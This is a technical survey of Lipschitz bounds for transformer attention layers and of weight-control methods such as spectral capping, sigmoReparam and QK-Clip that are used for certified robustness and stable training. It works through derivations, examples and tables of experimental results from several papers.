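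Tying the query and key matrices makes each token's query equal to its key. A token's score with itself is then 0, the highest possible score, and another token at distance r gets at most e^(−r²) times that token's weight on itself (with the factor 1/√k absorbed into r²). This bound falls much faster than r grows. In the earlier example of one-dimensional tokens 0, t and −t, with query, key and value weights all equal to 1, the slope of the first output with respect to the first token peaks at about 1.65, near t = 1.35, and falls back toward 1 as t increases. With dot-product attention, the slope was 6,667 at t = 100.

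Kim and colleagues prove that L2 attention is not Lipschitz when the query and key matrices are arbitrary rather than tied. For example, take a query weight of 2, key and value weights of 1, and two tokens at t and 3t. The first token's query is at 2t, equally far from both keys, so it splits its attention evenly between two values that are 2t apart. Moving the second token by a small ε then moves the first output by about (½ − t²)ε, which is −99.5ε for t = 10. The size of this change grows without limit as t increases, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

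The extra matrix W_Q W_Qᵀ removes another obstacle to a Lipschitz bound. A head's queries usually have fewer entries than its tokens, so two tokens can have similar queries and still lie very far apart in directions that W_Q discards. Because the attention weights depend only on distances between queries, such a distant token can still get a large weight. Multiplying the output by W_Q W_Qᵀ removes those directions from the values too. Kim and colleagues expect this to do little harm, since each head's output also passes through a freely learned value matrix.

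### Where log n comes from

A single distant token has almost no weight, but many distant tokens together can have a lot. Suppose n − 1 tokens all lie at squared distance y from the first. Their average squared distance under the first token's attention weights, counting the token itself at distance zero, is

(n − 1) y / (e^y + n − 1).

This expression is small when y is either small or large. Setting its derivative to zero shows that its maximum, L, satisfies L e^(L+1) = n − 1. L is about 2.6 for 100 tokens, 4.4 for 1,000 and 6.4 for 10,000, so it grows slightly more slowly than log n.

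For one-dimensional tokens and weights of 1, the output changes by at most 2L times the change in the query, plus 2L times the change in the keys, plus the change in the values. If we measure the largest change in any single number, the bound is therefore 4L + 1, or 11.5 for 100 tokens and 26.4 for 10,000. If we measure Euclidean length instead, the bound is √n times as large for n tokens, or about 115 and 2,640. Neither bound depends on the size of the tokens.

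In general, the norms of the weight matrices multiply these figures. For one head, the printed Euclidean bound mistakenly contains ‖W_Q‖ where the argument requires ‖W_Q‖². For example, given a sequence of one token, a query weight of 2, and value and output weights of 1, the layer multiplies the token by 4, but the formula gives a bound of 2. The bound for the largest single entry has the correct power of ‖W_Q‖.

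To test whether the Lipschitz constant really grows like log n, as their upper bound does, Kim and colleagues searched for inputs with a large Jacobian norm. They used one head, one-dimensional tokens and 50 random starting points for each length between 100 and 1,000 tokens. The largest norms they found grew at nearly the same rate as the bound but stayed below it by a constant gap. The search gives only a lower bound on the largest norm, so the gap may exist because the search missed larger norms or because the upper bound has a loose constant.

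### What L2 attention costs in a language model

Dividing L2 attention by a number above its Lipschitz bound gives a layer f with Lipschitz constant below 1, which makes x + f(x) invertible. Kim and colleagues first tested invertibility without this division, using randomly initialized attention with 8 heads and 64 tokens. They multiplied the attention output by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, added the input, and tried to recover the input from the sum by repeated substitution. They chose sequences with one token at zero, where dot-product attention has large derivatives. Recovery worked for L2 attention when the multiplier was small enough and failed for dot-product attention.

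They then trained transformers to predict text character by character on Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus. Changing only the scores from dot products to distances left performance about the same. Tying the query and key matrices made performance slightly worse, and giving the tied model extra parameters to compensate didn't help. Dividing by the bound, the step that guarantees invertibility, reduced performance further. The table shows each model's best test loss when trained at a fixed learning rate.

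| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2, tied weights | L2, divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | training failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | training failed | 1.027 | 1.029 |
| 18 | training failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Extra layers recover most of the lost performance. The invertible version needs 16 layers to reach 1.029, close to the 1.017 that dot-product attention reaches with 8. The dot-product model failed to train at a fixed learning rate with more than 10 layers, though deeper transformers of this kind can train with a carefully tuned learning-rate schedule.

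These models had bounded attention layers, but Kim and colleagues left the rest of the transformer unchanged, so the full networks were not invertible. The models were also tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that an attention layer with a proven Lipschitz bound can learn character-level text about as well as an ordinary one, but it doesn't show whether this holds for larger models.

### Rescaling the scores

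LipschitzNorm, from Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), keeps the dot product and divides every score by a number computed from the whole sequence. Let u be the Frobenius norm of all the queries together, v the length of the longest key, and w the length of the longest value. As Mukherjee, Patro and Namboodiri (2021), in *Attentive Contractive Flow with Lipschitz Constrained Self-Attention*, give the version for transformers, the score of i and j is

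qᵢ · kⱼ / max(uv, uw, vw).

Each product in the denominator limits one effect. Changing a query by one unit changes its scores by at most v, and those scores determine the weights on values of length up to w, so dividing by at least vw keeps the combined effect at most 1. Dividing by at least uw does the same for changes in the keys. Dividing by at least uv keeps the scores between −1 and 1, which prevents one token from receiving most of the attention of all the others.

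For self-attention, the resulting bound is e^√3 + 2√6, or about 10.6, for any sequence length and token size. It applies to attention as a function of its queries, keys and values, so the weight matrices that produce them contribute their own factors.

The drawback is that attention becomes nearly uniform on long sequences. If n queries have equal length, u is √n times that length, and no score can exceed 1/√n in absolute value. With 196 image patches, scores lie between −0.071 and 0.071, so the largest weight in a row is at most 1.15 times the smallest. The layer is then close to plain averaging, which has a small Lipschitz constant anyway.

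Dasoulas and colleagues designed LipschitzNorm for graph attention networks, in which each node of a graph attends to its neighbours. They found that gradients exploded in deep versions of these networks, and that LipschitzNorm substantially improved performance at depths of 10 to 30 layers. The gain was largest on tasks where a node's label depends on distant parts of the graph. This is evidence that the rescaling helps training, but it is little evidence about robustness, which they didn't set out to test.

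### Lipschitz attention in image generators

Mukherjee and colleagues put L2 attention and LipschitzNorm into flow-based image generators. These models learn an invertible map between images and simple random noise, then run it backwards to produce new images. Many consist of residual layers x + g(x), so they need g to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. The table shows bits per dimension, which measures how well the model fits the images (lower is better).

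| Model and dataset | No attention | L2 attention | LipschitzNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Flow, MNIST | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Residual Flow, CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Residual Flow, ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 4.01 | 3.86 | not reported |
| Invertible DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.25 | 3.14 | not reported |
| Invertible DenseNet, ImageNet at 32 × 32 | 3.98 | 3.75 | not reported |

Attention usually helps. L2 attention performs better than LipschitzNorm on the handwritten digits of MNIST, but worse on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

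The guarantee of invertibility is weaker than it appears. Mukherjee and colleagues divide L2 attention by the Euclidean bound as printed, which is missing a power of ‖W_Q‖. Inside the branch g, they also multiply the result by a learned number γ and add the layer's input back, which raises this step's Lipschitz constant to as much as 1 + |γ|. The constant of g need not be below 1 unless the surrounding convolutions shrink changes enough to compensate.

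### Dividing scores by d instead of √d

The original transformer divides the dot product of each query and key by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Newhouse and colleagues point to a footnote in which the transformer's designers explain that two random vectors whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1 have a dot product of typical size √d. But queries and keys can become aligned during training, and the dot product of two such vectors is about d when they are perfectly aligned, so Large and colleagues divide by d instead.

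They measure changes by the largest root-mean-square (RMS) size of any token. Write ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ for these sizes across all queries, keys and values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of a query and a key, divided by d, is at most ‖q‖‖k‖. If the queries, keys and values change by small amounts dq, dk and dv, then:

- The changed values move each output by at most ‖dv‖, because each output is an average of values.
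- The changed queries move each score by at most ‖dq‖‖k‖. The output changes by the covariance between the score changes and the values, which is at most ‖dq‖‖k‖‖v‖.
- The changed keys contribute at most ‖q‖‖dk‖‖v‖ in the same way.

When all queries, keys and values have size at most 1, changing them by dq, dk and dv changes the output by at most ‖dq‖ + ‖dk‖ + ‖dv‖, so attention is 1-Lipschitz with respect to the sum of the three changes. In self-attention, all three inputs come from the same tokens and each can change by the full amount, so the sum can be three times the change in the tokens. Newhouse and colleagues therefore multiply the output by one third. The same bound holds with the masking used in text models.

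Their best-performing transformers don't keep tokens at size 1, so they also need a bound for larger inputs, which their Theorem C.1 provides. The steps above show that the constant is at most the larger of 1 and ‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), where ‖q‖, ‖k‖ and ‖v‖ are upper limits on the sizes of the queries, keys and values. When all three limits are 4, the bound is 16. Dividing by √d instead of d would multiply the query and key terms by √d, which is 8 for vectors of 64 entries.

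The bound doesn't depend on sequence length, partly because of the norm it uses. A certified bound on the total Euclidean change across the sequence still includes a factor of √n, where n is the sequence length.

Using queries and keys of size 1 also limits how strongly attention can focus on one token. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so among 1,000 tokens, a single token can receive at most about 0.7% of the weight. With queries and keys of size 4, scores can reach 16, and one token can receive nearly all the weight. Focusing attention on a few tokens therefore requires larger queries and keys or multiplying the scores by a constant larger than 1, and either change raises the Lipschitz bound.

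### LipsFormer

LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, replaces every component that lacks a Lipschitz constant. Its scaled cosine attention divides each query, key and value by its length, with a small ε added under the square root as in normalization layers. The scores are the dot products of the normalized queries and keys, multiplied by a number τ. The output is the weighted average of the normalized values, multiplied by a number ν.

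Query-key normalization alone leaves the values unbounded, as the earlier example with values 2t apart showed. Normalizing the values too removes the second factor of t. Applying the steps from the previous design, now with Euclidean length, gives

Lip ≤ ν (‖W_V‖ + τ‖W_Q‖ + τ‖W_K‖) / √ε

when we measure the largest change in any single token. Neither n nor the token size appears, but ε does. For ν = 1, τ = 10, matrices with spectral norm 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound is about 6,600.

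The other replacements are simpler. CenterNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries and multiplies by d/(d − 1), so its Lipschitz constant is almost exactly 1 before the learned scale is applied. Each residual branch is multiplied by a small learned weight, which slows the growth of the bound with depth. Spectral initialization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so every matrix begins training with spectral norm 1.

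On ImageNet, a LipsFormer based on the small Swin vision transformer reached 82.7% accuracy after 300 epochs without the usual learning-rate warm-up, and one based on CSwin reached 83.5%. These results suggest that the design achieved its aim of stable training.

They don't show that the trained networks had small Lipschitz constants. Newhouse and colleagues object that LipsFormer doesn't constrain its weight matrices during training. The bound above contains three of those matrices, so it can grow as they do. The architecture guarantees that a Lipschitz constant exists if ε is positive, but its size is known only after training. Brau and colleagues likewise consider Lipschitz transformers better suited so far to stabilizing training than to certification.

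### Sigmoid attention

In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, Ramapuram et al. (2024) replace the softmax with a sigmoid, σ(s + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s−b)), applied to each score s separately, so the weights in a row no longer have to sum to 1. They set b = −log n so that a row of zero scores gives weights of about 1/n.

The Jacobian is easier to bound because changing one score affects only one weight. Let σ_max be the largest weight, σ′_max the steepest slope of the sigmoid at any of the scores, and m the mean squared length of the tokens. Then

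local Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖V‖ (n σ_max + 2n σ′_max ‖A‖ m).

The first term comes from the values and the second from the queries and keys. The bounds for softmax attention depend on the longest token, but this one contains the mean squared length, so a single long token affects it less unless that token also produces very large scores.

With b = −log n, both n σ_max and n σ′_max are at most e^B, where B is the highest score. The bound then does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with B. For large scores, a better estimate uses the fact that a sigmoid weight is at most 1 and its slope is at most ¼, a constant that Luo and colleagues confirm is exact. The bound is then at most ‖V‖ n (1 + ‖A‖m/2).

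The layer's Lipschitz constant can actually grow in proportion to the number of tokens n. If 100 one-dimensional tokens all equal 5 and A = V = 1, every score is 25, far above log 100 ≈ 4.6, so every weight is almost 1. Each output is then nearly the sum of all 100 tokens rather than their average. Moving all tokens by 0.01 moves every output by about 1, so the layer multiplies the change by about 100. With softmax attention, every output would move by 0.01.

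Sigmoid attention is also not globally Lipschitz, because it still multiplies tokens by tokens. For the tokens 0, t and −t, the slope of the first output is 0.25 + 0.375t², compared with 0.33 + 0.67t² for softmax. Its advantage is that its Lipschitz constant has a simple bound when the inputs are bounded. Ramapuram and colleagues report that it performs as well as softmax attention on language, vision and speech, as long as training begins with small attention outputs.

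### Doubly stochastic and orthogonal attention

The factor √n arises because columns of the softmax weight matrix can sum to far more than 1. Sinkhorn attention makes every column sum to 1, as the rows already do, by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the exponentiated scores. The resulting weight matrix is doubly stochastic, so its spectral norm is at most 1. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections also use doubly stochastic mixing matrices.

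Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, uses this form of attention for models that apply the same block many times, where a constant above 1 could compound at every repetition. The bound for attention with normalized inputs is

(1 + 2B e^(4B)) ‖W_V‖ ‖W_O‖,

where W_O is the output matrix and B grows with the query and key matrices. Sequence length doesn't appear. For value and output matrices of norm 1, the bound is 1.3 at B = 0.1 and 110 at B = 1, so it is useful only when the scores stay small.

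Pethick also proposes an RMSNorm with scale τ and ε = τ², which avoids the steep slope of ordinary normalization. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, but it barely normalizes tokens much smaller than τ. A layer built this way doesn't need to normalize queries and keys separately.

Doubly stochastic attention weights are incompatible with the causal mask used in text generation, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is 1. The weights each token receives must also sum to 1, so no later token can attend to the first. The second token can then attend only to itself, and the same argument applies to each later token. The only doubly stochastic matrix that satisfies the mask is therefore the identity, which passes no information between tokens.

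*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (Xu et al., 2023) constrains the weight matrices instead. It makes every linear map in attention orthogonal, so that each preserves lengths, and then bounds the remaining softmax-weighted sum by combining the sensitivities of its individual weights. Orthogonality alone doesn't give a Lipschitz bound, so the guarantee depends mostly on the bound for the weighted sum. In the example with tokens 0, t and −t, the query, key and value weights are all 1, which is already orthogonal for single numbers, yet the slope still grows like t².

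### Attention as a gradient-descent step

Residual connections make it hard to reach a Lipschitz constant of 1, because a change in the input passes directly to the output and, in the worst case, the resulting change in the branch adds to it. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) uses a branch whose change can only oppose the change in the input.

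Let yⱼ be token j multiplied by a learned matrix. The score of i and j is the dot product xᵢ · yⱼ, the softmax turns the scores into weights Pᵢⱼ, and the layer returns

xᵢ − η Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ yⱼ.

The weighted average Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ yⱼ is the gradient, with respect to xᵢ, of the logarithm of the mean exponentiated score. This function is convex, and the layer takes one gradient descent step on it with step size η.

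When xᵢ moves and the yⱼ stay fixed, the Jacobian is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the yⱼ under the attention weights. Because C is a covariance matrix, its eigenvalues lie between 0 and M², where M is the length of the longest yⱼ. For any η up to 2/M², the eigenvalues of I − ηC therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in the query at any sequence length. The same idea gives a 1-Lipschitz feed-forward layer, x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), for any τ up to 2/‖W‖².

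The small step size limits how far the layer can move a token to at most ηM, which is at most 2/M. If the longest yⱼ has length 100, no token moves by more than 0.02. A smaller matrix reduces M and allows larger moves, but it shrinks the scores in the same proportion, so attention becomes less selective. The design also uses one matrix where ordinary attention has separate score and value matrices.

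A Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the query is a weaker guarantee than a constant of 1 for the whole sequence, because in self-attention every token is also part of the context for the others. Suppose all tokens equal the same number x between −1 and 1 and the learned matrix is −1. Then M is at most 1, so η = 2 is allowed, and every output is x − 2(−x) = 3x. If all tokens move together by some amount, each output therefore moves three times as far. Furuya and colleagues prove that the layer also has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the context, but this constant depends on the set that contains the tokens.

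They compare their layer with one from *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence* (2026), which also starts from convex functions but uses proximal maps. A proximal map evaluates the gradient at the output z instead of the input x, so computing it requires solving z = x − η × (gradient at z). This is harder than taking one explicit step, but the map is 1-Lipschitz for every step size η, so M no longer limits η.

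### What gradient-step transformers can represent

Furuya and colleagues prove that their Lipschitz-constrained gradient-step transformers can still approximate any function that satisfies the same constraints. Each such function takes a query and a collection of context tokens and returns one number. It is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, where the 1-Wasserstein distance compares contexts as distributions of tokens. For any chosen error, some gradient-step transformer with the same two bounds stays within that error for every query and context in a bounded set. The same network works for contexts of every length.

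The proof uses a result about building complicated functions from simple ones by taking maxima and minima. For example, maxima and minima of lines with slopes 1 and −1 can form zigzags that approximate any 1-Lipschitz curve on an interval as closely as desired. In general, a family of functions can approximate every function within the Lipschitz limits if it meets two conditions. The maximum and minimum of any two members must also belong to the family, and for any two inputs and any pair of outputs the limits permit, some member must take those values at those inputs. Furuya and colleagues show that gradient-step transformers meet both conditions. To form a maximum, the network must run two smaller networks in parallel, and each pair of parallel attention layers becomes two attention layers in the combined network.

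The theorem proves only existence and doesn't bound the depth or width needed. It also covers only functions that output a single number, since vectors have no natural maximum or minimum. It therefore doesn't apply to a classifier that outputs many scores or a language model that outputs one for each token in its vocabulary.

The theorem also does not directly provide a trainable architecture. Its networks begin with an affine map and end with a linear readout, and neither has a limit on its norm. Furuya and colleagues consider only networks that satisfy the Lipschitz limits as a whole. The theorem establishes that enough such networks exist, but training could produce a network outside the limits unless the training method also constrains the affine map and the readout. They add that the permitted step size in each layer depends on where that layer's inputs can lie, which is difficult to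 estimate in practice.

### The designs compared

The bounds in this table use different norms, so the designs can't be ranked by their growth rates. All the bounds depend on the weight matrices except those for LipschitzNorm and gradient-step attention. In gradient-step attention, the learned matrix instead limits the permitted step size.

| Design | How changes are measured | Growth with n | Growth with token size | Main cost |
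|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attention | Largest single entry | log n | None | Equal query and key matrices |
| L2 attention | Euclidean length | √n log n | None | Equal query and key matrices |
| LipschitzNorm | Euclidean length, for queries, keys and values | None | None | Nearly uniform attention on long sequences |
| Scores divided by d | Largest RMS size of a token | None | Quadratic above size 1 | Little selectivity at size 1 |
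| Scaled cosine attention (LipsFormer) | Largest Euclidean length of a token | None | None | A factor of 1/√ε |
| Sigmoid attention, b = −log n | Euclidean length | None for small scores, n for large ones | Exponential for small scores, quadratic for large ones | No global constant |
| Sinkhorn attention on normalized inputs | Euclidean length | None | None, but exponential in B | Incompatible with masking |
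| Gradient-step attention | Euclidean length of one query, context fixed | None | None, but the step shrinks | Small updates and a shared matrix |

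## Can a whole transformer be trained under an enforced bound?

The bounds on the redesigned attention layers still depend on the weight matrices, which change at every training step. Bounding a whole transformer therefore requires a training procedure that keeps the weights small. In July 2025, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with up to 145 million parameters this way. Their models have no normalization layers, divide attention scores by d instead of √d, scale GeLU down so that its steepest slope is 1, and use convex combinations as residual connections. With these choices, the norms of the weight matrices determine a Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

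### How to keep weight matrices small

Enforcing a limit on a matrix's norm means undoing whatever growth the last training step caused, so it helps to know how large that growth can be. AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, rescales every entry of the update separately. If each entry of a 768 × 768 matrix moves by the learning rate η, the update's spectral norm can be anywhere from 28η to 768η. The newer optimizer Muon takes the running average of the gradients, sets all its singular values to about 1, and multiplies the result by η, so the update's spectral norm is about η.

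With Muon, even ordinary weight decay caps the norm of a weight matrix. At each step, weight decay shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − λη and Muon's update adds at most η to the norm, so a norm of w becomes at most (1 − λη)w + η. The two effects balance at w = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a norm that starts below 10 never exceeds 10.

Newhouse and colleagues compared weight decay with six other methods, including these three:

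- Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by a number that brings its largest singular value down to the cap.
- The spectral hammer sets the largest singular value to the cap and leaves the others alone.
- The spectral soft cap applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to every singular value x. This lowers large values and barely affects small ones. Both steps are matrix polynomials, so they need no costly singular value decomposition. The method picks the smallest α that cancels the largest growth a Muon step can cause at the cap.

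For example, suppose a matrix has singular values 2, 2 and 0.5, the cap is 2, and a Muon step adds 0.1 to each singular value.

| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, λ = ½ | 2, 2 and 0.575 |
| Spectral normalization | 2, 2 and 0.571 |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 2.1 and 0.6 |
| Spectral soft cap, α ≈ 0.031 | 2, 2 and 0.600 |

The hammer fails with Muon because Muon can raise several singular values at once. It is better suited to AdamW, whose updates tend to concentrate in a few directions, but it doesn't guarantee the bound there either.

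In 2,400 training runs of small image classifiers and transformers, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Among the image classifiers trained with Muon, only spectral normalization, the soft cap and a harder variant of the soft cap came within 1% of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay while lowering the bound.

### From weight norms to a bound for the model

Distance here means the largest root-mean-square (RMS) size of any token, and matrix norms are the matching RMS norms. Attention's Lipschitz constant grows with token size, so the calculation first bounds the token size at every layer and then combines the layers' constants.

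This example has one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer, each with a residual connection that averages the layer's input and output equally. Every weight matrix has norm 3, and the input tokens have size at most 1.

1. Token size: Attention averages values of size at most 3. The output matrix multiplies them by up to 3, and the design divides the result by 3, so the layer's output has size at most 3. Averaging this with the input gives tokens of size at most 2.
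2. Attention: Queries, keys and values all have size at most 3, so attention has a constant of at most 3 × 3 = 9 with respect to the sum of their changes. A unit change in the tokens can change each of the three by 3, for a total of 9. The output matrix and the division by 3 cancel, which leaves 9 × 9 = 81. The residual connection averages this with 1, giving 41.
3. Feed-forward layer: The two matrices give 3 × 3 = 9, and averaging with 1 gives 5.

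The bound for both layers is 41 × 5 = 205. With norms of 2 it would be about 21, and with norms of 1 it would be exactly 1.

Depth makes this much worse because token sizes also compound. The feed-forward layer can raise the token size from 2 to about 9. A second attention layer with the same norms would then have a constant of about 6,500 instead of 81.

The published procedure mistakenly divides the feed-forward constant by 1.1289, the maximum slope of GeLU, although the scaled GeLU already accounts for that factor. The division is valid for the token size but not for the Lipschitz constant. Correcting it raises the bound by a factor of at most about 4 over 12 feed-forward layers.

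### Results on Shakespeare and internet text

The first transformers predicted Shakespeare's text character by character. A model with three blocks and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29, and a model with a bound of about 6 reached a loss of 1.20. A widely used public baseline reached 1.47. The baseline was larger and trained for longer, but it used AdamW and may not have been well tuned.

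These models needed a cap of around 2 on the weight norms. If every norm had been 2, the first attention layer alone would have contributed a factor of 3.5, so many of the norms probably stayed well below the cap. Newhouse and colleagues also had to halve the learning rate with each residual layer back from the output, and they don't know why this was necessary.

The larger models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text. The main baseline came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible.

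| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Norms capped at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Norms capped at 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Norms capped at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |

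The baseline's loss of 3.280 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among about 27 tokens. The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.047, which corresponds to about 156 tokens, so it had learned something about text but far less than the baseline. Most of its bound comes from the last step, which multiplies the output scores by 8. The 24 residual steps before it contribute a factor of 1, with every norm at 1.

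Matching the baseline required a weight cap of 16 and four times as many training tokens, still less than a third of the 8.9 billion used by the older public model on which the speedrun is based. The same architecture diverged without weight caps, so the caps keep training stable in place of normalization.

LipsFormer's accuracy with its original optimizer was only 22.7%, so Newhouse and colleagues trained it with Muon, which favours it in the comparison. But they computed its bound from LipsFormer's own theorem, which puts it at a disadvantage because the theorem contains a factor of about 2N² that the bound in the previous section avoids. With their value of N = 128, dropping this factor would lower LipsFormer's total by roughly 50 powers of ten over 12 attention layers. The two totals, 10¹³⁰ and 10²⁶⁴, also use different norms, so they don't show which model is more sensitive.

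### What does a bound of 10²⁶⁴ mean?

Applying the rules above to 24 residual layers, with every norm at its cap of 16, gives a Lipschitz bound of about 10²⁷⁵. This is close to the reported 10²⁶⁴, and norms below the cap or smaller attention scores could account for the difference. About 220 of the 275 powers of ten come from the upper bounds on token size, which are squared in each attention layer's constant. By the last layer, the calculation allows tokens of size 10²⁰, while the largest activation in the real model was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

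The calculation therefore allows for tokens far larger than those measured. But even a proof that no token ever exceeds size 160 would only lower the bound to about 10¹⁰⁷, because the weight norms still multiply across 24 layers. Such a proof would also have to cover every possible input, and the measurement covers only one batch.

The baseline's largest activation of 148,480 exaggerates its difference from the bounded transformer. The baseline normalizes its tokens before each layer, so their raw size has little effect on what the layer receives. Small activations may still help with low-precision arithmetic, which represents a narrower range of numbers, and Newhouse and colleagues suggest testing this.

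The bound is useless as a guarantee. If the highest score leads the second highest by 10, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ certifies a distance of less than 10⁻²⁶², far below the rounding error of the model's own arithmetic. The bound is also very sensitive to small errors in enforcing the cap. Spectral normalization used a quick approximation that let norms exceed the cap by about 10%. By the same rules, raising every norm from 16 to 17.6 multiplies the bound by about 10²². With a cap of 1, the same overshoot raises the contribution of the residual steps only from 1 to about 1.27.

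### Why large attention scores can destabilize training

Weight limits have been more useful for stable training than for guarantees. Training changes the weights rather than the input, but a network's sensitivity to one is related to its sensitivity to the other. When an early layer's weights change, the input to later layers changes too, and the Lipschitz constants of those layers limit how much they can amplify that change.

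Attention scores are a particular concern because doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples every score. Suppose a token's two highest scores are 1,000 and 995, which gives the first token 99% of the attention. If a weight update raises the second score by 1%, to about 1,005, the second token gets 99% instead. With scores of 10 and 9.95, the same relative change raises the second token's share of attention only from about 49% to 51%.

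In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked how concentrated attention becomes during training by measuring the entropy of each row of attention weights. This entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and log n when n tokens share it equally. Across several tasks, very low entropy appeared together with an oscillating or diverging loss.

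One experiment tested whether concentrated attention causes the instability by multiplying all the attention scores of a vision transformer by ten during training. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, drove the attention entropy almost to zero and made training unstable. When the change was made at epoch 50 instead, the model recovered, though its final accuracy was lower. So a sudden rise in scores can cause instability, depending on the stage of training.

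Their theorem gives the lowest entropy an attention row can have for a given s, where s is the spectral norm of the merged query-key matrix times that of X Xᵀ. For 100 tokens, this minimum falls from 4.6 at s = 0 to 2.5 at s = 5 and 0.05 at s = 10. The minimum is a worst case, so large weights allow attention to concentrate but don't force it to.

### σReparam

As a remedy, Zhai and colleagues propose σReparam, which replaces each weight matrix W with γW/σ(W), where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix has spectral norm |γ|. They argue that without this change, the spectral norm of an Adam-style update grows at least like the square root of the matrix's width, so the norms of large matrices can grow quickly.

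A standard vision transformer diverged on ImageNet in seven of eight training settings. With σReparam and no pre-norm layers, it converged in all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. σReparam also allowed a translation model with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers to train stably.

σReparam doesn't enforce a Lipschitz bound, because γ can grow as far as training takes it. This freedom seems to matter a lot for accuracy. A vision transformer with σReparam reached 82.2%, while one with plain spectral normalization, which fixes the norm at 1, reached only 69.8%. Newhouse and colleagues found a similar loss in text models when they capped all norms at 1.

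### Query-key clipping

Muon makes growing attention scores a more urgent problem. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with about a trillion parameters that Moonshot AI trained with Muon. In an earlier test with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually led to loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) and sometimes to divergence. Query-key normalization wasn't an option, because Kimi K2's attention stores keys in compressed form and never computes them in full when generating text.

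QK-Clip checks the largest score of each attention head after every training step. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the method shrinks that head's query and key matrices so that the same score would equal τ. With τ = 100 and a largest score of 400, it halves both matrices, which divides every score in that head by four. Scores exceed the threshold in only a few heads, and the method does not rescale the others.

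The largest scores in Kimi K2 soon rose to 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through training, then fell to a lower, stable range without further adjustment. The loss never spiked during training on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI did not train a second trillion-parameter model without clipping, so the evidence for clipping's effect comes from the smaller run.

QK-Clip gives no Lipschitz bound either. The *Kimi K2* report defines the largest score as a maximum over the current training batch, so another input can exceed it. Large negative scores don't trigger the rule, and it doesn't change the value, output or feed-forward matrices. Even with scores limited to 100, one token can receive practically all the attention.

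Other developers have since adopted the method. *Motif 3* describes clipping every 10 steps, with a threshold of 100 in the main training phase and 200 for inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. *DriveZero* (2026) uses a threshold of 1,000 in a vision model for self-driving cars and shows loss spikes only without clipping. Converting that model to 16-bit arithmetic produced a mean absolute error of 0.004 with clipping, compared with 0.032 with query-key normalization.

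Large scores don't always cause trouble, though. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found scores of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished language model. Further training with either AdamW or Muon changed the maximum score by no more than 1%, and clipping was unnecessary. That training changed the norms of the query and key weights by less than 0.05%, which suggests that fast growth in the scores is more dangerous than their size.

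### Weight control in larger models since 2025

Newhouse and colleagues suggest that enforcing a Lipschitz bound might directly prevent loss spikes in very large models. Nobody appears to have tested this yet, and their 145-million-parameter model still seems to be the largest transformer trained under a bound on the whole network. Research in 2026 has instead focused on controlling weights or updates to improve stability.

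Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, object that QK-Clip treats a symptom. They trace the instability to Muon setting all singular values of an update to 1, which strongly amplifies directions where the gradient was weak. Their optimizer lowers singular values above a threshold and keeps the rest. With a threshold of 1, the values 5, 1 and 0.01 become 1, 1 and 0.01, whereas Muon turns all three into 1. In tests on GPT-2-style models, training stayed stable at learning rates where existing versions of Muon diverged. The method limits the size of each update but not of the weights, since many small updates in the same direction can still add up to a large norm.

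*Muown* (2026) reports that, in a model with 500 million parameters, the spectral norm of a matrix rose in step with the length of its longest row. Freezing the row lengths at their initial values kept training from diverging at a high learning rate.

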